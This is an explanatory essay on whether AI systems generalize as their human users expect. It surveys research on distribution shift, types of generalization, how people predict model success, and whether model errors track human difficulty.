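# Testing whether AI systems generalize as their human collaborators expect

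## Unfamiliar cases and what a collaborator expects

Generalization means applying knowledge or skill from past cases to new ones. Researchers test it in an AI system by giving the system cases that differ from its training data and scoring the answers. People who work with the system watch it handle some cases, infer how it will handle others, and act on what they infer. Researchers can also test whether these inferences are correct.

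Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a small example of the inference going wrong. A user asks GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a stanza rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The model explains it clearly and correctly, but when the user asks for text in that scheme, it supplies words that do not rhyme. When the user asks whether they rhyme, it answers that they don't.

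The researchers tested seven models in the same way on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time both at producing an example and at editing one, and it misclassified somewhat more than a quarter of ready-made examples. As qualitative evidence that the tasks were not simply hard, the paper gives examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make.

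The user's expectation would have been sound with a human partner. Someone who believes a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can catch the mistake with a question or two. Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this idea. Let H be the set of interpretations of a concept that people actually hold, and let c be the correct one. A minimal set of questions S is a "keystone" if the only member of H that agrees with c on every question in S is c itself. Exams work on people because H is small and examiners know roughly what is in it. A language model may hold an interpretation outside H, in which case it can answer every question in S correctly and still get the next request wrong.

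More recent systems perform at a much higher level but are still uneven. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model scored only 50.1% on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks. People score 90.1%, according to the United Nations University. The two AI results may come from different models, but few people who had watched a system solve olympiad problems would think to check whether it could read a clock.

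### Three questions

Cases like these run together three questions that need separate tests:

- Is the system accurate on familiar cases, the kind its training data contained?
- Is it accurate on unfamiliar ones?
- Can its partner predict which cases it will get right?

The rhyme failure is mostly relevant to prediction. ABAB verse is common in English, so the request was probably familiar to GPT-4o and new only to the user, who had not yet seen the model try it.

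*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents the human partner's trust in the system as a function m that labels each input x "trust" or "don't trust." A perfect m would assign "trust" to exactly the inputs that the system gets right. Real ones are less accurate because people build them from a limited number of encounters. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use to do this the human generalization function.

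A system's accuracy alone does not determine how good m can be. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems with the same expected performance of 62.5%. System A does worse as the road gets more winding, and system B as the fog gets thicker. The performance of two others depends on both conditions together. The failures of the last two follow some complicated pattern, or none. If every trip either succeeds or fails, a passenger who could foresee all the failures would take the car on five trips out of eight and always arrive. If the failures had no pattern, he could expect three in eight of his trips to fail, whichever ones he chose. The paper concludes that, other things being equal, people should prefer the more predictable system. A stronger conclusion would require weighing the consequences of failure, since a system that always fails is perfectly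 predictable but useless.

### Distributions and how they shift

Testing whether a case is familiar requires a precise definition of "familiar". A distribution is the range of cases a system receives and how often each kind occurs. If x is an input, such as the text of a product review, and y is the right answer, such as "positive", the distribution gives every pair a probability p(x, y). A case is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from one that differs in a stated respect. A benchmark is a curated set of questions with a rubric for grading the answers.

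In the traditional, in-distribution test, researchers shuffle a collection of examples, train the model on one part and score it on the rest. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample from the same pool, but we can't infer from that score how it will do on questions from a different pool. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) recounts how researchers in natural language processing (NLP) ran into this limit. Scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tasks, climbed from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Over the same period, many studies found models that had top scores on random splits but failed when the test data differed from the training data.

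The probability of a pair factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and each kind of distribution shift changes some of these factors and leaves others unchanged. The definitions of the first two kinds below come from *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025).

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays. A sentiment classifier meets reviews of a product that has only just gone on sale.
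- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays. A diagnostic system from a quiet winter goes to work in a flu epidemic.
- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara.
- Full shift: p(x) and p(y|x) both change. Developers adapt a translation model to a new pair of languages.

Label shift can cause many errors, even though it looks like the most harmless kind of shift. Suppose that 80% of people with flu cough and that 10% of people without it do. When one patient in ten has flu, the probability that a coughing patient has it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. When half the patients have flu, it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. The disease and its symptoms haven't changed, but the best guess about a coughing patient has switched from "no flu" to "flu". A system that still relies on the old frequencies will be wrong about most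 coughing patients.

Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), which other writers call "concept shift", so readers comparing papers have to check which distribution changed.

Some distribution shifts are impossible for any system to handle. If p(y|x) can change in arbitrary ways, a model can't learn the new right answers from its training data, which is why *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) adds that no model can generalize to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution, and that even reasonable shifts are hard to handle all at once. We can therefore answer whether a system generalizes out of distribution only after specifying what differs from the training data and by how much.

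Deciding whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) takes judgment. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, none of them dinosaurs, so a picture of a dinosaur is plainly OOD for a classifier trained on it. A slightly degraded picture of a cat is less clear, and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that whoever builds an OOD test set has to decide subjectively where to draw the line. The relevant distribution also depends on the use. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), it is the distribution of labels for most classifiers. For a game-playing agent that wasn't designed to leave its training environment, it is the distribution of inputs.

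One way to avoid the ambiguity is to call a set of cases OOD whenever the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user sets. This rule is simple and may be good enough for an alarm that monitors a deployed system. But it can't help a collaborator find out whether the system does badly on unfamiliar cases, because it makes that true by definition.

### Several abilities under one name

A shift describes the data but doesn't specify which ability a test is meant to measure, and "generalization" can refer to quite a few abilities. In a 2023 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers containing 619 generalization experiments and sorted them into six types.

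Two of the types draw most on the study of human language. Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of familiar parts. Structural generalization concerns only grammatical form, not meaning. For example, a psychologist's "wug test" checks whether a child can inflect an invented noun, and researchers have borrowed the idea to test models.

Three more types of generalization concern where a model has to apply what it has learned. In cross-task generalization, the model faces a different kind of problem, as when a model that learned to continue text has to answer questions. Cross-language generalization can be uneven in ways that a user would struggle to predict. After training on labeled English examples, Multilingual BERT, an early language model, did well in languages with other scripts but had systematic trouble with languages whose word order differs from English, such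 as Japanese. Cross-domain generalization covers changes of genre, topic, community or period, such as moving from edited prose to the noisy text of an internet forum.

Robustness, the sixth type, is the ability to solve a task without relying on a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Hupkes and colleagues' main example is natural language inference, in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In popular datasets for this task, pairs with negation in the second sentence tended to be labeled "contradiction". Models could therefore get many answers right without using the first sentence, and they did poorly on other datasets for the same task.

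Evidence for one of these abilities is weak evidence for the others, and everyday requests combine them. For example, a lawyer who has seen a model summarize English contracts might ask it for an informal Portuguese email about one. She is then relying on transfer across task, language and domain at once. If the email is bad, she will not know which kind of transfer failed.

### Human and machine generalization

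People tend to judge a machine's abilities by what they know of other people. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) explain why that standard misleads in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, a perspective paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. In their account, people can generalize from a few examples, recombine what they know, and cope with noise and novelty because they bring common sense and causal understanding to each new case. Statistical systems, which include language models, work from correlations in large amounts of data. They are efficient and can represent very complicated relationships, but they can be expected to generalize only within the range the data cover.

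Ilievski and colleagues point out that a classifier that has to tell oranges from avocados might come to rely on color alone. It could be highly accurate on ordinary photographs, but it would presumably label an unripe green orange "avocado", an error that a person who knows both fruits would be unlikely to make. Ilievski and colleagues call this sort of failure overgeneralization, in which the system is confidently wrong because it ignores a difference that matters. Undergeneralization is the opposite fault, in which a change that should not matter, such as a slight disturbance of the camera, alters the answer. People overgeneralize too, for example when they stereotype, but in ways that other people have learned to expect.

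The contrast is coarse because it compares whole families of methods, and the paper reports no new experiment. Its summary table lists statistical methods as failing to learn from a few samples, but its text describes large language models as remarkably able to do so from examples in a prompt. The contrast is better read as a list of places where human expectations may be wrong than as an assessment of any current model.

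None of this implies that a good collaborator has to think like a person. A pocket calculator does not do arithmetic the way its owner does, but she can predict its behavior almost perfectly, including its failures: it will report an error if she divides by zero, and it will give no warning if she adds when she should have multiplied. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes predictability from reliability because failures can themselves be predictable. Human performance is also not always the right target. Hupkes and colleagues note that models already beat people at identifying which language a text is in, and would hardly be useful if they didn't.

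Ilievski and colleagues similarly argue that effective teamwork requires the results of a system's generalization to fit human concepts, but does not require this of the process behind them. They add that the doctor needs some access to the concepts and relations behind a system's answer when, for example, the system reports one type of tumor and the doctor diagnoses another, because comparing the answers cannot settle the disagreement.

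Ilievski and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure how far test cases have shifted from the training data, look for both over- and undergeneralization, and separate recall of training examples from real transfer. For human-AI teams, researchers should also record how well the task went, how the people involved experienced it, the long-term effects of the collaboration, and how much each party contributed and was accountable for. Testing the team as well as the model matters because, in many domains, human-AI teams still do worse than the best model or the best person working alone. Ilievski and colleagues also want people to be able to assess a system's answers and see the reasons for them. This helps people judge an answer they already have, but to decide which cases to hand over, they need to predict how the system will perform. Ilievski and colleagues found little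 research on how well human-AI teams generalize.

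## How people predict success from a few examples

An accuracy score depends on the questions asked. Researchers choose the questions when they test an AI system, but a collaborator using it chooses her own, partly based on what she expects it to get right. Vafa and colleagues built their study of the human generalization function around this difference.

Let f be a model, f(x) its answer to question x, and t(x, f(x)) the grade, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If question x makes up a share p(x) of a test, the model's accuracy on the test is

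Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)),

summed over all questions. The shares are the same whichever model takes the test. In use, the shares come from the deployment distribution h(x|f), the cases people actually give the model. Accuracy is then

Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)).

Switching to another model changes this second score in two ways. The new model gets different questions right, and people ask it different questions because they have different beliefs about what it can do.

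### How a better model can score worse

A model that correctly answers every question another model does, and some more, will score at least as high on any fixed test, but it can score lower when people choose which questions to ask each one.

Vafa and colleagues give an example with three topics: arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions on each. The weaker model can only do arithmetic. The stronger model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who judges the weaker model correctly gives it only the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. If he sees the stronger model do well and concludes that it can handle all of mathematics, he gives it all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right. The stronger model's accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker one. On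 a fixed test of all 300 questions, the stronger model would score 67% and the weaker one 33%.

The user still gets twice as many right answers as before, so he may well be better off. If a right answer does him 1 unit of good and a wrong one does him c units of harm, the net benefit is 200 − 100c with the stronger model and 100 with the weaker one. He should prefer the stronger model unless a wrong answer harms him more than a right one helps him (c > 1). Wrong answers are likely to be that harmful if he is calculating drug doses, but this is unlikely if he checks every answer anyway.

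Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible for any such pair of models if the stronger one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. The proof uses hypothetical people who ask the stronger model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. Nobody behaves like this, so the proof shows only that a fixed test can't rule out a reversal. To find out whether reversals happen in practice, we need to know how people form their beliefs.

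### Measuring what people infer from one answer

The survey by Vafa and colleagues measured this process one step at a time. A respondent read a question x and estimated the chance that a large language model would answer it correctly. She then saw how the model had answered a different question, x', and could revise her estimate. The first estimate is her prior belief, b(x|f). The second is her posterior belief, b(x|x', f), which the human generalization function produces.

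The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that its creators picked because language models struggled with them. Respondents came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and each judged 15 pairs of questions. The survey didn't name any model.

In a pilot survey, people didn't change their estimates at all for most random pairs of questions, which means the function is sparse. For example, most people infer nothing about arithmetic from a correct answer about a television sitcom. Random sampling would have filled most of the survey with such pairs, so the researchers ran it in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972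 examples, including 492 test pairs, each judged by at least eight people.

They then tested how well a program could predict whether people would change their estimate of x, given the text of the two questions and whether the model had got x' right. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair where people changed their estimate than to one where they didn't. Random guessing gets 0.5. A program given only whether the answer to x' was right got 0.60, and one also given whether the questions came from the same task got 0.69. BERT got 0.81. GPT-4 got only 0.64, but it was given just ten examples, while BERT was trained on more than 18,000.

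People's inferences therefore have a common pattern that a program can learn. But the 0.81 probably overstates how well it would do on ordinary pairs, because the test used extreme cases, which should be easier to tell apart. Two-thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that BERT had ranked most likely to change beliefs, and the rest came from the 1% it had ranked least likely.

People change their beliefs about a model more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. On random pairs, BERT predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also matters. People are unlikely to revise their view of a model's ability in chemistry because it answered a basic question about color correctly, but more likely to do so if it got the color question wrong.

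These habits would be harmless if they worked as well on language models as on people. Vafa and colleagues tested this in a small side study of high school chemistry and logical deduction questions. Respondents knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which were which. Their confident predictions that an answer would be right or wrong were correct more often when a person had given the answer. Since respondents couldn't tell the two apart, they can't have been applying a special theory of AI, and the same inferences fit people better. The study used 585 pairs of questions and human answers from only 15 people, so it is suggestive at best.

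### Do stronger models mislead people more?

The best-known claim in the paper is that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people become overconfident in them. To test this, Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models using a score they call weighted generalized accuracy. If y is the grade on question x and b is a person's posterior belief, the score for one pair is

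y b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

The score is higher when people have high belief in the model on questions it gets right and low belief on questions it gets wrong. The weight α sets how much the wrong answers count. Someone who weighs errors this way should use the model only when her belief that it will be right is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99. The researchers averaged the score over 500 random pairs of questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1.

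| Model | 99% threshold | 95% | 90% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.392 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.466 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.388 | 0.390 | 0.396 | 0.494 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.386 | 0.388 | 0.395 | 0.499 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.384 | 0.387 | 0.393 | 0.517 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.393 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 0.382 | 0.386 | 0.397 | 0.528 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.381 | 0.384 | 0.393 | 0.512 |
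| GPT-4 | 0.379 | 0.386 | 0.408 | 0.569 |

GPT-4 is the best of the eight models at a threshold of 50% but the worst at 99%, where the much smaller Alpaca is the best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

At the 99% threshold, the first- and last-place models differ by only 0.013. With α at 99, wrong answers determine nearly all of the score, so it is roughly the average of 1 − b over the questions a model got wrong, where b is people's estimated belief that the model would answer correctly. On those questions, b was a little over 60% for all eight models, and GPT-4 and Alpaca differed by a point or two.

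The paper and its appendices give no error estimates for these scores. If GPT-4 got 150 of the 500 questions wrong, and beliefs about those 150 had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of its score would be about 15/√150, or 1.2 points, nearly as large as the whole gap. These inputs are guesses, and some of the error would cancel when comparing models because they all faced the same questions, but the ranking at 99% could easily be noise.

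The score also penalizes models for wrong answers that would do no harm in practice. Someone who uses a model only when she is 99% sure it will be right would not use it on a question where she is 62% sure, but a wrong answer there still counts against the model, because the score is based on her belief rather than her decision about whether to use the model. The 99% column is therefore weak evidence about what happens when cautious people choose the questions.

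The beliefs in the table are also estimates. BERT predicted whether a person would change her mind, and the researchers filled in the new belief from survey averages for right and wrong answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a 2026 paper on using language models to simulate survey participants, warns of a related risk, that researchers can come to expect a model to generalize as people do when its responses resemble human judgments. BERT was trained for this one task, but nobody checked its estimates against people's actual beliefs about GPT-4. Real users know which model they are using and presumably expect more of GPT-4 than of Alpaca.

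Part of the ranking may follow from the set-up. A more accurate model gets x' right more often, which raises people's belief that it will get x right. If it then gets x wrong, that belief counts against it. At the 50% threshold, the bias instead favors more accurate models, since a model that people mostly trust can raise its score just by being right more often.

Results are similar on weighted cross-entropy, a second measure in the appendix. GPT-4 is the best of the eight models at the 95% threshold, second worst at 98% and worst at 99%, so the reversal appears only at extreme thresholds. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so the table can't show whether current systems mislead people more or less than these did.

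### Expectations borrowed from other people

The survey is more informative about how people reason, and other experiments help explain the pattern it found. These experiments suggest that people expect an AI system to be better than a person but to have much the same relative strengths and weaknesses, or even more uniform abilities.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers picked AI systems about as accurate as the human partners on each topic. Workers who got no feedback guessed, on average, that an AI partner had beaten them by 3.0 points but a human partner by only 0.8.

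Feedback helped, mostly over the first four to six sets. By the end, workers still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues analyzed the estimates with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the simplest version, the expected score depends on a − d, where a is ability and d is difficulty. Here, a and d were the values the workers seemed to have in mind. A model with a separate ability for each topic fit the estimates better than a model with one general ability, so the workers noticed strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, although the actual correlations were similar. Even after 16 rounds of feedback, they underestimated how uneven the AI's abilities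 were. A belief like this leads the user in the calculus example to hand over all 300 questions.

People also assume that what is hard for them is hard for an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection" and derive its effects from a simple model of ability. Suppose you think a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. You expect a strong system to solve 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, and a weak system to solve 80% and 20%. By Bayes' rule, your belief that the system is strong should change from 50% as follows:

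- It fails an easy problem: 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or 9%.
- It fails a hard problem: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80), or 27%.
- It solves an easy problem: 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80), or 55%.
- It solves a hard problem: 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20), or 78%.

Failure on an easy task is strong evidence that a system lacks ability, while success on one is very little evidence that it has ability, which would explain the color and chemistry example. This reasoning is sound if the task is easy for the system, but it goes wrong when people instead judge by what is easy for them.

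To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how often people got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) solved 82% of them, but it showed almost no difficulty concordance, which is the tendency of a system to err more on the items people find harder. They then paid 911 participants for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's performance.

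The average prediction was 80%, very close to ChatGPT's actual success rate. But participants overestimated its chances on the easiest problems, which they put at about 90%, and underestimated them on the hardest, which they put at 65%. They also updated as the theory predicts: their confidence fell further when they saw it fail an easy problem and rose further when they saw it solve a hard one. The effect was moderate. For each additional 10 percentage points of difficulty, confidence fell about 0.8 points less after a failure and rose about 1.6 points more after a success.

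Many requests have no right answer, and in those cases people seem to project their own preferences onto the AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people to make choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, and then to predict what an AI chatbot would choose on a human user's behalf. The chatbot was GPT-4o. Given 100 tokens to share with a stranger, participants gave away 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems that participants had faced themselves, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's.

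Participants' predictions also leaned toward their own choices. Someone who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. The more generous participants also predicted a more generous AI in a problem they had not faced before, so they weren't just repeating earlier answers. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI projected their own choices less or predicted better. In a follow-up with 300 new participants, people projected about as much onto other people, but their average predictions were considerably more accurate. In the chemistry and logic study, too, a similar habit worked better for predicting people than for predicting AI.

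Kelly and colleagues found, by contrast, that people relied less on their own ability when they judged an AI's trivia scores than when they judged a person's. The two results are compatible, because knowing few capital cities is a poor reason to think a computer knows few, but someone who finds it natural to share 30 tokens may find it hard to imagine what else a helpful assistant would do.

He and colleagues also show in theory how such beliefs can make an improvement harmful. In one example, a user must pick a number, and a guess will typically be off by 10. She can put effort into investigating or leave the choice to an AI system, but she recognizes only half of the system's bias. If the system is off by 21, she expects it to be off by 10.5 and doesn't use it. A new version is off by 19, so she expects 9.5 and delegates the choice whenever investigating seems to take too much effort. She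 is then off by 19, when a guess would typically have been off by 10. Unlike the calculus user, who got more right answers despite a lower success rate, she is worse off. The example depends on the system being close to her threshold for using it, and the experiment measured predictions without letting anyone delegate.

### From expectations to use

Wrong expectations affect outcomes only if they change what people do. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether they do by having 117 participants each make 60 decisions about whether to give a math problem to a person or an AI. People succeeded 78% of the time on one kind of problem and 23% on the other, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. Participants saw the result of each decision, and at the end they chose who should handle ten more problems of each kind.

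When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it all the work. When it appeared as an impersonal "black box", 15% did, and the share who split the work correctly rose from 55% to 73%. Giving the AI all the work lowered the expected score only slightly, to 13.2 right answers out of 20 from 14.4 with the best split. Still, many people failed to find that split after 60 rounds of feedback, and changing how the AI was presented was enough to help.

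Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real cases in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more reasonable than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the unreasonable mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were in fact useful, so Dreyfuss and Raux argue that parents read too much into the unreasonable mistakes.

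*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find that errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones, although the researchers expected this and the results above suggest it. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with branches. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves and earning $0.50 for each success. The auction's rules made it best for them to bid what the chance was worth to them.

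More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

This doesn't establish that people are indifferent to where errors fall. With a standard error of about a cent, the data are compatible with an effect of up to roughly three cents, half the effect of going from one error to five. Bids also responded only weakly to the number of errors. Someone who cared only about expected earnings should have bid $0.45 if they thought the tool would succeed 90% of the time, and $0.25 if they expected 50%. The average bids differed by six cents instead of twenty, perhaps because participants doubted their own prompts or disliked risk. Averaging over diagrams of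 mixed difficulty would also hide the response of a participant who had learned the pattern, since that person should bid less on easy diagrams and more on hard ones.

Measures of opinion show the opposite pattern. In the same experiment, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones, according to questionnaires given before and after (p = 0.036, one-sided test). *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports a similar effect in ratings of an AI that looks for people in images. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered the system's rating by about 30 points, and missing someone who was easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more than that. People may think less of a tool for making a mistake on an easy task and still be willing to pay nearly as much for it.

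Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two properties of an error pattern. Alignment is how well the pattern matches what the user expected beforehand. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are roughly right needs only a few examples to confirm them. But users can also reach clarity without alignment, through long experience or because the pattern is easy to notice.

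In the diagram experiment, failure on the simplest diagrams was surprising but easy to spot, especially as participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty. If people mainly care about how clear a pattern is, they had little reason to bid less. This could also explain why Dreyfuss and Raux found a clearer effect on beliefs, since their participants saw a single result and had to rely on their assumptions for the rest.

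The explanation was developed after the data came in, and the experiment didn't vary how clear the pattern of errors was. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up that would vary this by making errors either random or dependent on something users rarely notice, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect hiding the pattern to reduce people's reliance on the tool more than putting the errors on easy tasks would.

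## Whether a system fails where people expect it to

Checking an AI system's answers takes time, so most people check some and accept the rest. A natural rule is to check answers to hard questions and trust answers to easy ones. This works only if most of the system's errors are on questions people find hard.

Suppose a system answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and gets 20 wrong. Its user checks only the hard answers and catches every error in them. She misses two errors if 18 of the 20 are on hard questions, but ten if the errors are split evenly between easy and hard. In both cases, the system is 90% accurate and she checks 100 answers.

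### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether this rule is safe. They used 32 language models: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. The models answered five kinds of question in 15 natural wordings each, producing about 4.2 million answers.

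To measure how hard a question is for humans, the researchers asked people how likely the average person was to get it wrong. For four of the five kinds of question, they then found a property that tracked these expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They put difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100, where 35 means that people expect 35% of people to fail.

| Kind of question | Questions | Basis of the difficulty score | Example and its score |
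|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120: 35 |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | "ngiotuq" (quoting): 50 |
| Geography | 2,341 | Obscurity of the city | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto: 92 |
| Science | 1,544 | Human judgments | What light does in a diamond: 37 |
| Transforming text | 730 | Length of text and amount of change | Extracting the domain from an email address: 39 |

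The researchers graded each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals, hedges and text that doesn't address the question. They used these grades to measure three things:

- Difficulty concordance is how sharply success drops as questions get harder. It is perfect if a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it.
- Task avoidance is how often a model avoids a question instead of answering it wrongly.
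- Prompting stability is the chance that an answer keeps its grade when the same question comes in another wording. The researchers calculate this separately for answers that start out right and answers that don't, and average the two.

Concordance is different from correlation. If a model's success rate falls steadily from 70% on the easiest questions to 10% on the hardest, difficulty has a perfect (negative) rank correlation with success, but a user can't safely trust the model on any question. High concordance also isn't always better. A model that gets 95% right at every level of difficulty has very low concordance, because its success rate doesn't change with difficulty, but most people would prefer it to one that is perfect on the easier half and useless on the rest.

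Zhou and colleagues found the first of these patterns. The models made more errors on harder questions in nearly every case, so difficulty for humans predicted the models' success well. But the models also failed on some of the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. GPT-4 came close to being an exception only on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

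Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were right more often and less sensitive to wording. But the training also led models to give wrong answers where they would previously have declined to answer, and GPT-4 almost never declined. Models didn't avoid hard questions much more than easy ones, so users couldn't count on them to decline questions that were too difficult.

Mistakes in short additions and short anagrams are better evidence that systems fail on easy questions than mistakes in geography are. The geography question about Toronto, a famous city, scores 92 for difficulty, which means people expect almost everyone to fail it. Even the "easiest" geography questions are therefore not ones that people find easy.

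The researchers also asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. Engadget, in *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, reports that these judges typically accepted 10% to 40% of wrong answers as right. They didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder, though people could tell which ones were hard. The models and the judges both made few mistakes only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to verify.

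Imperfect checking weakens the rule even when errors are concentrated on hard questions. The user in the earlier example could overlook a quarter of the errors in the answers she checked. She would then miss 6.5 errors on average instead of two if 18 were on hard questions, and 12.5 instead of ten if half were.

All the models in the *Nature* paper date from 2023 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering). Zhou and colleagues later published examples from newer systems, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. It unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which has an extra m, instead of "yummy". The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they show that newer systems still had it, but not how common it was.

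### Reasoning models

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests later models more systematically. It uses mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, 339 of which have published error rates from large numbers of examinees. It therefore measures difficulty by how often people failed, not by how often other people expected them to.

With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.5 got 87.6% of the questions right, GPT-5.1 got 93.2% and Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4%. Among the leading commercial models, the error rate rose by less than 0.4 percentage points for each additional percentage point in the examinees' error rate. The examinees' results explained 27% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy with reasoning off, and 18% with it on. Human difficulty therefore predicts where these models fail, but only weakly. The weakness of that prediction matters little for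 Gemini 3 Pro on this exam, because it made only about two errors.

Extra reasoning can also cause errors on easier questions. Among the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of examinees got wrong, three open models answered between 2.0% and 5.4% correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. These losses are small compared with the gains. The model with the largest loss rose from 6.5% to 61.7% on the whole set. But a user who turns on reasoning to make a model safer probably doesn't expect it to cause new errors on easy questions.

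Park and colleagues also claim that models with nearly the same accuracy can have opposite patterns of failure. Their evidence is a score called difficulty-aligned reasoning gain (DRG). Reasoning can lower the share of questions on which a model's error rate is higher than the examinees'. DRG is the drop in that share on hard questions minus the drop on easy ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +24.3.

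This evidence is weak because DRG measures a change, which depends on where the model started. Suppose reasoning brings s down to 10% on both easy and hard questions for two models. Both started at 100% on hard questions, but on easy questions the first started at 100% and the second at 80%. The first has a DRG of 90 − 90 = 0 and the second has 90 − 70 = 20. To find out which errors remain, a user needs the error rates with reasoning on rather than the change.

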